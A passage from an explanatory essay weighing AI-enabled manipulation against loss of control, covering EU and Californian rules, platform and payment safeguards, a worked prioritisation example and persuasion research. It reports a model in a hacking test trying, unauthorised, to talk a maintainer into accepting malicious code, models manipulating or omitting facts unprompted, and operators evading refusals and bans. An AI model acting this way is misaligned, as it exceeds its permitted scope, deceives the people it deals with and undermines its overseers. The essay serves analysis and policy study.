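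A chatbot that poses as a lover and talks a widower into a fake investment would probably meet every condition. The Burke Institute's posts would be a much harder case: its operators deceived their readers, but most posts drew few views, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone made a harmful decision because of them. Elections are harder still, because even when a lie makes a voter switch parties, the harm lies in the combined effect of many such votes, and their number is hard to prove.

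The ban therefore mainly covers what El-Sayed and colleagues call outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests should go further than the law by counting failed attempts at manipulation.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European intelligence service could run a covert campaign without breaking this particular law. Foreign services have little reason to obey it. Regulators also need to identify an operator before they can fine it. OpenAI thought a commercial firm was behind the seven fake Iranian journalists but could not name it.

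Most legitimate political uses of AI fall outside the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation. The Act instead classes systems intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not weaken the ban.

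### The code of practice and a Californian contrast

The developers of the largest general-purpose models have further duties under the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they are meeting these duties. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to its text in Zacherl's unofficial online edition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

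The code requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Because these are separate risks, a developer can't answer a question about one by pointing to its work on the other.

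According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the code's key rule is that signatories must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and base their decisions to develop or release a model on the answer. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation under the European code, even though its own framework leaves it out. The rule is weakened because signatories largely decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, so the problems of setting a threshold for manipulation remain.

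California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is narrower. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's summary of its own framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

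Manipulation isn't on that list. An AI system that ran a billion-dollar fraud by itself might qualify, because the crimes include theft by false pretences, but an AI campaign that changed an election result would not, unless it also led to one of the listed disasters. Since SB 53 doesn't require an assessment of manipulation, the European code is the more likely reason that Anthropic's compliance framework includes one.

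### Stopping messages at the source

Laws and frameworks restrain an operator only through practical safeguards, the first of which act while the operator is still producing messages. A model can refuse to help, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when asked to promote a theory in the conspiracy theory experiments. In the same experiments, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less persuasive when it promoted a theory.

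Refusals are limited mainly because the model receives a request but no information about the campaign behind it. When the French agency LKM asked Claude to rewrite a news story, the request looked much like an ordinary editor's. Refusing all such requests would make a model useless to journalists. An operator who is refused can also reword the request or try a more compliant model.

Investigators can base account bans on months of activity across several linked accounts, rather than on a single request. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations this way. It is much less clear how much the bans hinder the operators. Anthropic (2026) tries to judge how much AI adds to the harm in each case by looking at speed, scale and depth. The same measure could show how much AI had helped banned operators if companies could follow them after the ban, but they rarely can. One operator that OpenAI had banned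 was later connected to an operation using Claude. Musser calculated that monitoring also does little to deter an operator who can switch to a comparable open-weight model.

### Limiting reach

Social media platforms can act once the messages are posted, whichever model wrote them. They look for accounts that share devices, post at the same time or promote the same links. In its threat report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said it had removed networks from China, Iran and Romania before they built real audiences on its apps. The Romanian network had 658 Facebook accounts. These removals are encouraging, but Meta was judging its own work, and nobody outside the company can tell how many networks it missed.

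Platforms can also be slow to act. X suspended the account that posted the false video about James Talarico only after the video had drawn more than 850,000 views. Platforms also have little to detect when an operation works through real people, such as the Russian research centre's local staff or the editors who published work by the fake Iranian journalists.

Identity checks make each fake account more expensive. Many platforms require a phone number, and an industry sells access to numbers for this purpose. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks the prices. Verifying a fake account cost about $0.26 with an American number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one.

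The price gap suggests that checks can raise an operator's costs almost twentyfold, although Japanese numbers may be expensive for other reasons too. The checks make accounts more expensive, and AI has done little to reduce that cost, whereas text now costs a small fraction of a cent per post. But a government could easily afford even the Japanese price. Stricter checks, such as requiring a passport, would stop more fake accounts but could expose dissidents and others who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

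### Labels

Labels on AI-generated content are meant to act when someone reads a message and decides whether to believe it, but they don't seem to make text less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the argument was, or whether they intended to share it.

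This fits the evidence that AI persuades people mainly by giving them a lot of information, since knowing who wrote a claim doesn't rebut it. The result may not apply to fake videos, which depend on viewers believing that a camera recorded a real event. It also doesn't cover false personas, which deceive people about who is speaking. For example, a "written by AI" label on the Burke Institute's articles would not have revealed their connection to Russia.

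The AI Act nevertheless relies partly on labels. Article 50 requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Publishers must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception makes sense for newspapers, but a propaganda site with a human editor could also claim it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, though the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

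OpenAI helps run C2PA, a body that sets a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to image and video files. The record can help an honest newsroom show where a picture came from, but anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot. Text is harder to mark because people can copy and reword it. In July 2026, Anthropic was still studying how to watermark its models' text by hiding a detectable pattern in it. Rules that require marking won't stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home and is willing to break the law.

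### Checks before the harm is done

Payment checks can still prevent a loss after someone has believed a fraudulent message. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, and a company can require a second employee to confirm it. These checks work equally well whether a person or an AI system wrote the message.

A quick report can help even after a victim has sent money. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to stop transfers in about 3,000 cases and froze roughly two-thirds of the money, or $562 million. The frozen money equalled only about 3% of the losses reported that year. Many victims realise too late that they have been scammed, and cryptocurrency is hard to recall. Scammers also coach victims to reassure bank clerks who become worried. Officials can't reverse a lie's effect on an election in a similar way, because they can't identify which votes it changed.

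## Manipulation compared with loss of control as a research priority

The European code of practice lists manipulation and loss of control as separate risks, but some of the same researchers could work on either. A psychologist who tests chatbots on volunteers could spend the next five years studying romance scams, or studying whether a model could persuade its supervisors to give it more freedom. Money and computing power are also scarce, so funders need a way to compare the two risks.

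### Probability, severity and what research can prevent

The usual test multiplies the probability of a harm, its severity, and the share of it that extra research would prevent. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a more detailed version, meant mainly for people choosing a career. It splits the good that one extra person can do into scale (how much better the world would be without the problem), solvability (how much of the problem would go away if people doubled their efforts) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem gets now).

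Every number in the following example is invented. A funder can pay for one of two research programmes, which cost the same and deal with harms over the next 20 years. AI-enabled manipulation has a 90% chance of doing serious harm in that time, and this harm counts as 1 unit. Loss of control has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would be 1,000 times as bad. The manipulation programme would prevent 2% of the harm it studies, and the loss-of-control programme would prevent 0.5%. The expected benefits are:

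Manipulation: 0.9 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.018

Loss of control: 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.005 = 0.05

On these numbers, research on loss of control does almost three times as much good. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| Manipulation is certain to do serious harm | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| Loss of control has a 0.1% chance, not 1% | 0.018 | 0.005 |
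| Research prevents 0.1% of loss-of-control harm, not 0.5% | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Research prevents 6% of manipulation harm, not 2% | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| The catastrophe is a million times as bad, not a thousand | 0.018 | 50 |

Raising the probability of manipulation from 90% to 100% does not change the ranking in this example, so the common argument for working on manipulation, that it is already happening, makes little difference. The ranking reverses if the probability of losing control is below 0.36%, or if the research would prevent less than 0.18% of the harm.

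The result in the last row depends heavily on values. 80,000 Hours judges scale mainly by the effect on future generations, so it would count an event that ended civilisation as far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. With a catastrophe a million times as bad, a programme that ended manipulation completely would score only 0.9, against 50 for one that barely reduced the risk of losing control. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born could choose the manipulation programme on the same evidence.

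The ranking also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, as malaria does next to global health. Testing whether models deceive their developers would probably rank above manipulation as a whole, and protecting pensioners from voice-cloning scams might rank above loss of control as a whole.

### The case for working on loss of control

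The worst outcome of losing control of AI may be permanent. Voters can usually remove a government that won office by lying, and a company that pays a fake invoice can change its procedures. But if people could no longer correct or shut down a powerful AI system, they might never regain control, so they would need the research before the first disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation.

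Manipulation also has more institutions working against it than loss of control does. Police forces, banks, platforms and electoral commissions have dealt with fraud and propaganda for decades, but none of them has had to deal with an AI system that resists its operators. Burtell and Woodside (2023) similarly argue in *Artificial Influence* that people have developed laws, social norms and markets over thousands of years to restrain one another's worst behaviour. AI systems, they argue, may change so quickly that new kinds of failure appear before anyone has worked out a response.

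This argument is easy to overstate. Reported losses to internet crime in the United States rose by 26% in 2025 despite those institutions, and a few years ago banks had no more experience with cloned voices than anyone else. Still, a new researcher probably adds less where thousands of people have already tried the obvious remedies. 80,000 Hours accounts for this by counting only deliberate work on a problem as effort, and lowering the problem's solvability score if other people's work has already used up the promising approaches.

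The biggest uncertainty is whether catastrophic misalignment is possible at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the risk "speculative", meaning that more research could show it is really zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled which. With nuclear war, they argue, more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

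Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put a dangerous system in charge of anything important, because it would fail its early trials. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked it to fetch them quickly, for example, would fail. The standard reply is that a capable system might behave well during the trials and badly afterwards. The two accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that AI itself will help to solve. Even if they are right, someone has to do the engineering, so their position is more a reason to expect this research to succeed than a reason not to fund it. If the risk turned out to be zero, learning that would also be valuable, because the researchers could move to other work.

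### The case for working on manipulation

People already use AI to manipulate others, which matters mostly because researchers can find out which safeguards work. When an experiment showed that labelling an argument as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive, developers and lawmakers learned that labels alone would not protect readers of text. Banks can compare losses before and after they start delaying unusual payments. Researchers who study loss of control can also run tests on current models, but they can't observe whether a safeguard has made a future catastrophe less likely. In the example, the manipulation programme needs to prevent about 5.6% of the harm to match the loss-of-control programme, and quick feedback is the most plausible way to reach that figure.

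However, the measurements are worse than one would expect from the number of experiments. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in hacking or mathematics.

A broader argument is that a misled public can't respond well to any other danger. Voters who believe false claims about AI might elect people who repeal safety laws, and false beliefs about pandemics or war could lead to similarly bad choices. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have imagined a company facing strict regulation that has its companion chatbots say they are afraid of being modified or shut down.

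This effect could matter even if it were small. In the invented example, suppose manipulation raises the chance of losing control from 1% to 1.2%. The extra 0.2% adds 2 units of expected harm, more than twice the 0.9 units that manipulation causes directly. A programme that prevents 2% of both harms would score 0.058, more than three times its original score and close to that of the loss-of-control programme, which would rise to 0.06. A small chance that manipulation helps a ruler become impossible to remove would add to its expected harm in the same way.

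But the 0.2% is as invented as the other numbers, and the evidence gives little reason to assume a large effect. Using a secretly slanted assistant for eight weeks hardly changed people's opinions. Governments also respond badly to risks for reasons unrelated to deception, such as tight budgets and elections every few years. And the argument can make almost anything look like a priority, since better schools and a healthier local press would help people respond to every danger too.

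### Resilience as an alternative to ranking

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not use the calculation. They regard probabilities of an AI catastrophe as personal judgements, because there are no earlier cases to estimate from, as an insurer has for car accidents, and no exact model, as a poker player has for the cards. These judgements often differ by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to reverse the ranking in the example. They also point out that the effects of policies are so uncertain that a measure meant to reduce the danger might increase it.

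"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, meaning early action to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Because a model can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or phishing, the paper argues that the main defences against misuse should be at the receiving end, such as spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. Such defences would often work against a misaligned AI system as well. If a company requires two people to approve a large payment, for example, an AI agent can't get the money by fooling only one of them.

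They sort the possible measures into four groups:

- **General strength:** protecting the free press and other foundations of democracy.
- **Preparation:** funding research on risks, making developers more open, and hiring technical experts into government.
- **Defences that help in any future:** early warning systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Defences that help only if AI stays manageable:** more competition, open models and wide access to AI for defenders.

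People who otherwise disagree could support the first three groups. The fourth shows why resilience can't entirely replace ranking the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that releasing powerful models openly could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they still advise governments to go ahead cautiously. That advice makes sense only to someone who already considers loss of control the less pressing risk. Elsewhere in the essay, they say that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as polluted information, lost trust and democratic decline become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones.

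Resilience also helps only if a society survives the shock and can recover. It is sensible to assume this for fraud and most elections, but people who worry about permanent loss of control doubt that it would hold in that case. A government with a fixed budget would still have to choose between, for example, fraud detection for small banks and a laboratory that tests models for deception.

In 2026 they restated their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They argue that restricting access to powerful models would delay their spread by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best ones. They therefore think the priority should be to prepare for wide access, for example by helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses.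 They acknowledge that the main obstacle is that resilience needs many agencies to act together, which the United States government has done little of so far. A strategy that depends on competent government in many places could fail even if it is right in principle, but so could a strict system for licensing models.

### AI systems that persuade for their own ends

To gain more freedom than its developers had given it, an AI system would often need people to help, for example by approving its code, giving it a password or ignoring a warning. Persuasion is one way to get that help, so experiments on how well models change minds are relevant to both manipulation and loss of control.

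*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an example from outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, a model in a hacking test tried to persuade the volunteer who maintained a piece of open-source software to accept malicious code. Nobody had authorised this, and contacting the volunteer was outside the scope of the test. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 records that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge.

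The model's approach resembled the XZ Utils operation, in which a false persona spent two years winning over an overworked maintainer. The model, however, was trying to finish its assigned task and showed no sign of seeking to escape or gain power. The effect on the volunteer would have been much the same if it had been, but the episode shows only that a model can turn to manipulation without being told to, not that it has dangerous aims of its own.

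#### Why persuasion might come early

Before ChatGPT's release, some alignment researchers argued that persuasive AI could become a serious problem years before AI systems could carry out long plans of their own. They expected persuasion to be unusually easy to train. A developer can find out within minutes whether a reply persuaded someone by asking them, whereas a year-long plan gives no useful feedback until the year is over. Models can also imitate the many skilled human persuaders.

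Training a model to explain things correctly is much harder than training it to persuade, because the developer needs an expert to check each explanation. A model that learns from ordinary users' ratings may therefore learn to say what users like to hear, even if no one intends it. By this argument, persuasion is a special case of the alignment problem, since the developer rewards something that is easy to measure and gets a model that pursues it at the expense of the truth.

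These researchers worried more about entire societies than about single elections. If AI made it easy to pass on an ideology intact, the most aggressive ideologies might spread fastest, and frightened parents might let their children hear only from an AI that shared the family's views. People could then lose the ability to notice and correct their mistakes, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

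They still ranked persuasion well below misalignment. One rough guess was that persuasion, as a separate problem, was about a tenth as large as misalignment. The same guess put the share of loss-of-control scenarios involving persuasion across a whole society at about a quarter, with some deception in nearly all of them. These figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, and nobody derived them from data. They suggest that even people who put loss of control first had reasons to study persuasion.

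They also had reasons for doubt. Humans evolved among other humans who wanted to exploit them, so it would be surprising if a stranger could easily talk people into important actions. Friends and partners have much more influence, but they gain it over months of contact. The researchers therefore set a very demanding standard for highly competent persuasion. Someone who knew they were talking to an AI that might be lying would still have about a 50% chance of coming away trusting it more than any other source. The experiments with debaters and canvassers didn't test anything close to that standard.

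#### Gradual loss of control

Burtell and Woodside connect persuasion to loss of control in a different way, one that does not require an AI system to plot against anyone. They define AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system changes its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. In 2022, for example, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not built it to convince him of that.

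Systems built to hold people's attention could do this on a larger scale. Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot designed for long conversations, averaged 23 exchanges per session, compared with 9 in text conversations between people. Recommendation systems, which choose the videos or posts that each user sees, may score better by changing the users themselves. They are scored on how well they predict what someone will click on, and people with extreme tastes may be easier to predict. In a simulation by researchers at Berkeley, some recommendation systems shifted users' preferences away from how they would otherwise have developed. Burtell and Woodside acknowledge that it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

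Their main argument is that if machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, for example because AI systems persuaded better than 99% of people and nobody regulated them, human beliefs would start to follow the machines' output. If a few people ran the machines, everyone else's beliefs would depend on those few. If nobody steered them, beliefs would drift towards whatever benefited the systems, such as beliefs that made people more predictable customers. False beliefs could also last longer, because a system could quickly invent an explanation for any fact that contradicted them.

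The case where a few people run the machines is closer to misuse, and the drifting case is closer to loss of control. An outside observer might have trouble telling them apart, because in both cases people's beliefs would change gradually, with no obvious moment to object.

The weak step in the argument is from persuasive ability to influence over society. AI has already beaten champion debaters in short text conversations, so part of the condition may be closer to being met than it was in 2023, but people still get most of their beliefs from sources other than AI. Burtell and Woodside also list reasons why AI might persuade less well than people do, including its lack of a body and of first-hand experience. The argument would be much stronger if most people let a single assistant choose their news.

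#### A prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also say that controlling AI would be much easier if worries about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. So even these critics treat research on persuasion as relevant to loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction remains open despite the experiment in which Claude raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. Participants were giving away part of an unexpected pound, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity willingly. Settling the question would require an ethical way to test persuasion when people have more to lose.

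The standard of persuading people to act against their own interests may also be stricter than an AI system would need. An engineer could approve a harmful change just because they believed it was safe and would let them finish work on time.

### Where the overlap ends

Many safeguards against misuse work by stopping the user. A developer can train a model to refuse fraudsters' requests and ban propagandists' accounts, but neither measure changes what the model itself tries to do. If a model manipulated people to reach a goal of its own, there would be no malicious request or user for these measures to block.

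A perfectly obedient model would manipulate people only if a user asked it to, but it would write whatever a scammer wanted. Someone who worried only about loss of control might still consider it safe.

The table shows which kinds of work help with each problem. The entries are judgements.

| Work | A person misuses the model | The model has aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how far models change minds | Helps | Helps |
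| Requiring a second person to approve payments or code | Helps | Helps |
| Training models to be honest | Helps until the person switches models | Helps if the training really works |
| Refusing harmful requests | Helps | Does little |
| Banning accounts | Helps | Does nothing |
| Looking for hidden aims in a model's reasoning | Does little | Helps |

Honesty is the most promising shared goal for work on manipulation and loss of control, but it means something different for each. Burtell and Woodside distinguish a truthful system, whose statements match the facts, from an honest one, whose statements match what it believes. Truthfulness would do more to protect the public from a propagandist's chatbot, while honesty would do more to help a developer who needs to know what a model is planning. Burtell and Woodside warn that training for honesty could instead teach a model to believe convenient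 falsehoods or make its lies harder to detect. A rule against false statements would not stop a model from misleading people by leaving out inconvenient facts, as GPT-4o did when told to promote conspiracy theories while keeping its statements accurate.

Researchers use even the shared measurements for slightly different purposes. For misuse, they need to know how persuasive a model is when instructed to persuade. For loss of control, they also need to know whether it manipulates people without being asked, and whether it behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. Google DeepMind's study is relevant to both because Gemini sometimes used manipulative techniques even when not instructed to, but the study could not show what Gemini would do with no assigned goal.

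The targets of manipulation also differ. Most experiments recruit members of the public, who know little about the subject and don't expect to be tricked. A model's overseers would be a small group of specialists who could read its logs and consult one another. They might be much harder to fool, or they might be too confident to check. Developers would learn more about loss of control from an experiment on people who supervise AI systems for a living than from another study of voters.

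### What researchers worry about

The best-known number in this debate comes from a survey of machine learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. People now often call such an estimate "p(doom)".

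If 5% replaced 1% in the invented example, the loss-of-control programme would score 0.25, about 14 times as much as the manipulation programme. But the researchers' 5% had no 20-year limit and could include extinction from misuse as well as from loss of control, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 5% is also the median of very different opinions from people who were experts in building AI systems, not in predicting disasters, and most of them gave their answers years before ChatGPT.

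Familiarity with the arguments seems to explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps people become worried once they understand the arguments, but it could equally be that people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

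A more recent survey asked about a wider range of dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. These were the most common choices:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
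| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Two of the five concern what people believe, so manipulation worries many experts. But the figures are less decisive than the ranking suggests. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and no risk came close to a majority. The shares for disinformation and consensus reality also can't be added together, because some experts probably chose both.

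The five-year limit favours harms that are already under way. An expert who feared an AI takeover in 2040 might reasonably have left it out. "Dangerous capabilities" could lead to misuse or to loss of control, so these answers don't show how the experts would compare manipulation with loss of control directly. The experts' chief worries also differed from their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the worries but twentieth by severity, although only specialists in each risk rated its severity.

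### What researchers work on

Some organisations' public research agendas cover both problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists human influence and autonomous systems as separate areas, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and societal resilience. AISI says its Human Influence team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in two years. Manipulation is less prominent in the leading developers' main frameworks, of which only Google DeepMind's has a threshold for it.

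A list of topics shows little about how an organisation divides its money or staff, and those numbers could reverse the ranking. 80,000 Hours expects each doubling of effort to bring roughly the same benefit, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Suppose 1,000 people worked on loss of control and 100 on AI manipulation. One more person would increase the effort on loss of control by 0.1%, or the effort on manipulation by 1%. If a doubling would solve the same share of either problem, that person would solve ten times as large a share of manipulation. In the original example, loss of control had an expected harm of 10 units, about 11 times the 0.9 for manipulation, so the two choices would be almost equally good. If only 50 people worked on manipulation, it would be the better choice.

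Anyone estimating how many people work on each problem would have to make difficult decisions about whom to count. A researcher who trains models not to deceive people is working on both problems. A bank's fraud team protects customers from AI-written scams but doesn't consider itself part of AI safety. Counting fraud teams would make manipulation look crowded, but leaving them out might make it look more neglected than it is.

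Narayanan and Kapoor think the larger gap is in the kind of research people do. They complain that AI safety research concentrates on what models can do, and that there is a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people actually use them. Reports by OpenAI and Anthropic have since described many cases, but the companies choose which ones to publish. Independent researchers with access to the companies' records could help fill this gap, and might also learn how often models manipulate people without being asked to.

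### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

Some critics think attention to loss of control harms work on present dangers. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Other critics add that talk of loss of control suits technology companies because it draws attention away from damage their products are already doing.

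Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in three experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants lived in the United States or Britain. Some read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely and how serious such outcomes would be, and in the third they rated capability, likelihood and seriousness.

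The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no reliable change in the third.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive.

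Participants in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe. They expected both to be about equally serious if they happened, which is odd because catastrophe includes human extinction. They may have struggled to rate events of such different sizes on a ten-point scale, or may not have taken the idea of extinction very seriously.

These experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't quickly distract people from the other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum reply, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It adds that Hoes had dismissed the catastrophic scenarios as "sci-fi doom", so any bias on her part would probably have favoured the opposite result. That is a fair reason to trust the finding, but the reply's conclusion is too broad. Participants read five headlines once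 and answered straight away, whereas the critics also worry about years of news coverage and about where governments and funders put their resources.

Budgets and parliamentary time are limited in a way that worry isn't, so a minister might care about both risks and still have time for only one bill. Hoes and Gilardi did not attempt to test this form of the claim. To do so, researchers would need to track grants, staff and parliamentary time before and after catastrophe became a popular subject, and compare them with what would have happened otherwise.

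Manipulation is also hard to classify as either a present or a future danger. Hoes and Gilardi list misinformation among immediate harms, but a ruler using AI to stay in power permanently would be a catastrophe. A funder who moved money from "doomsday" research to "present harms" could fund more work on deepfakes and less on whether models deceive their developers.

People who want the public to take AI risk seriously may do better by talking about present harms, whichever risk they care about most. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in such a scenario. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, based on earlier evidence and their own test of messages on 1,063 people. Their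 results concern which messages move people, so a funder can't use them to decide which risk is worse.
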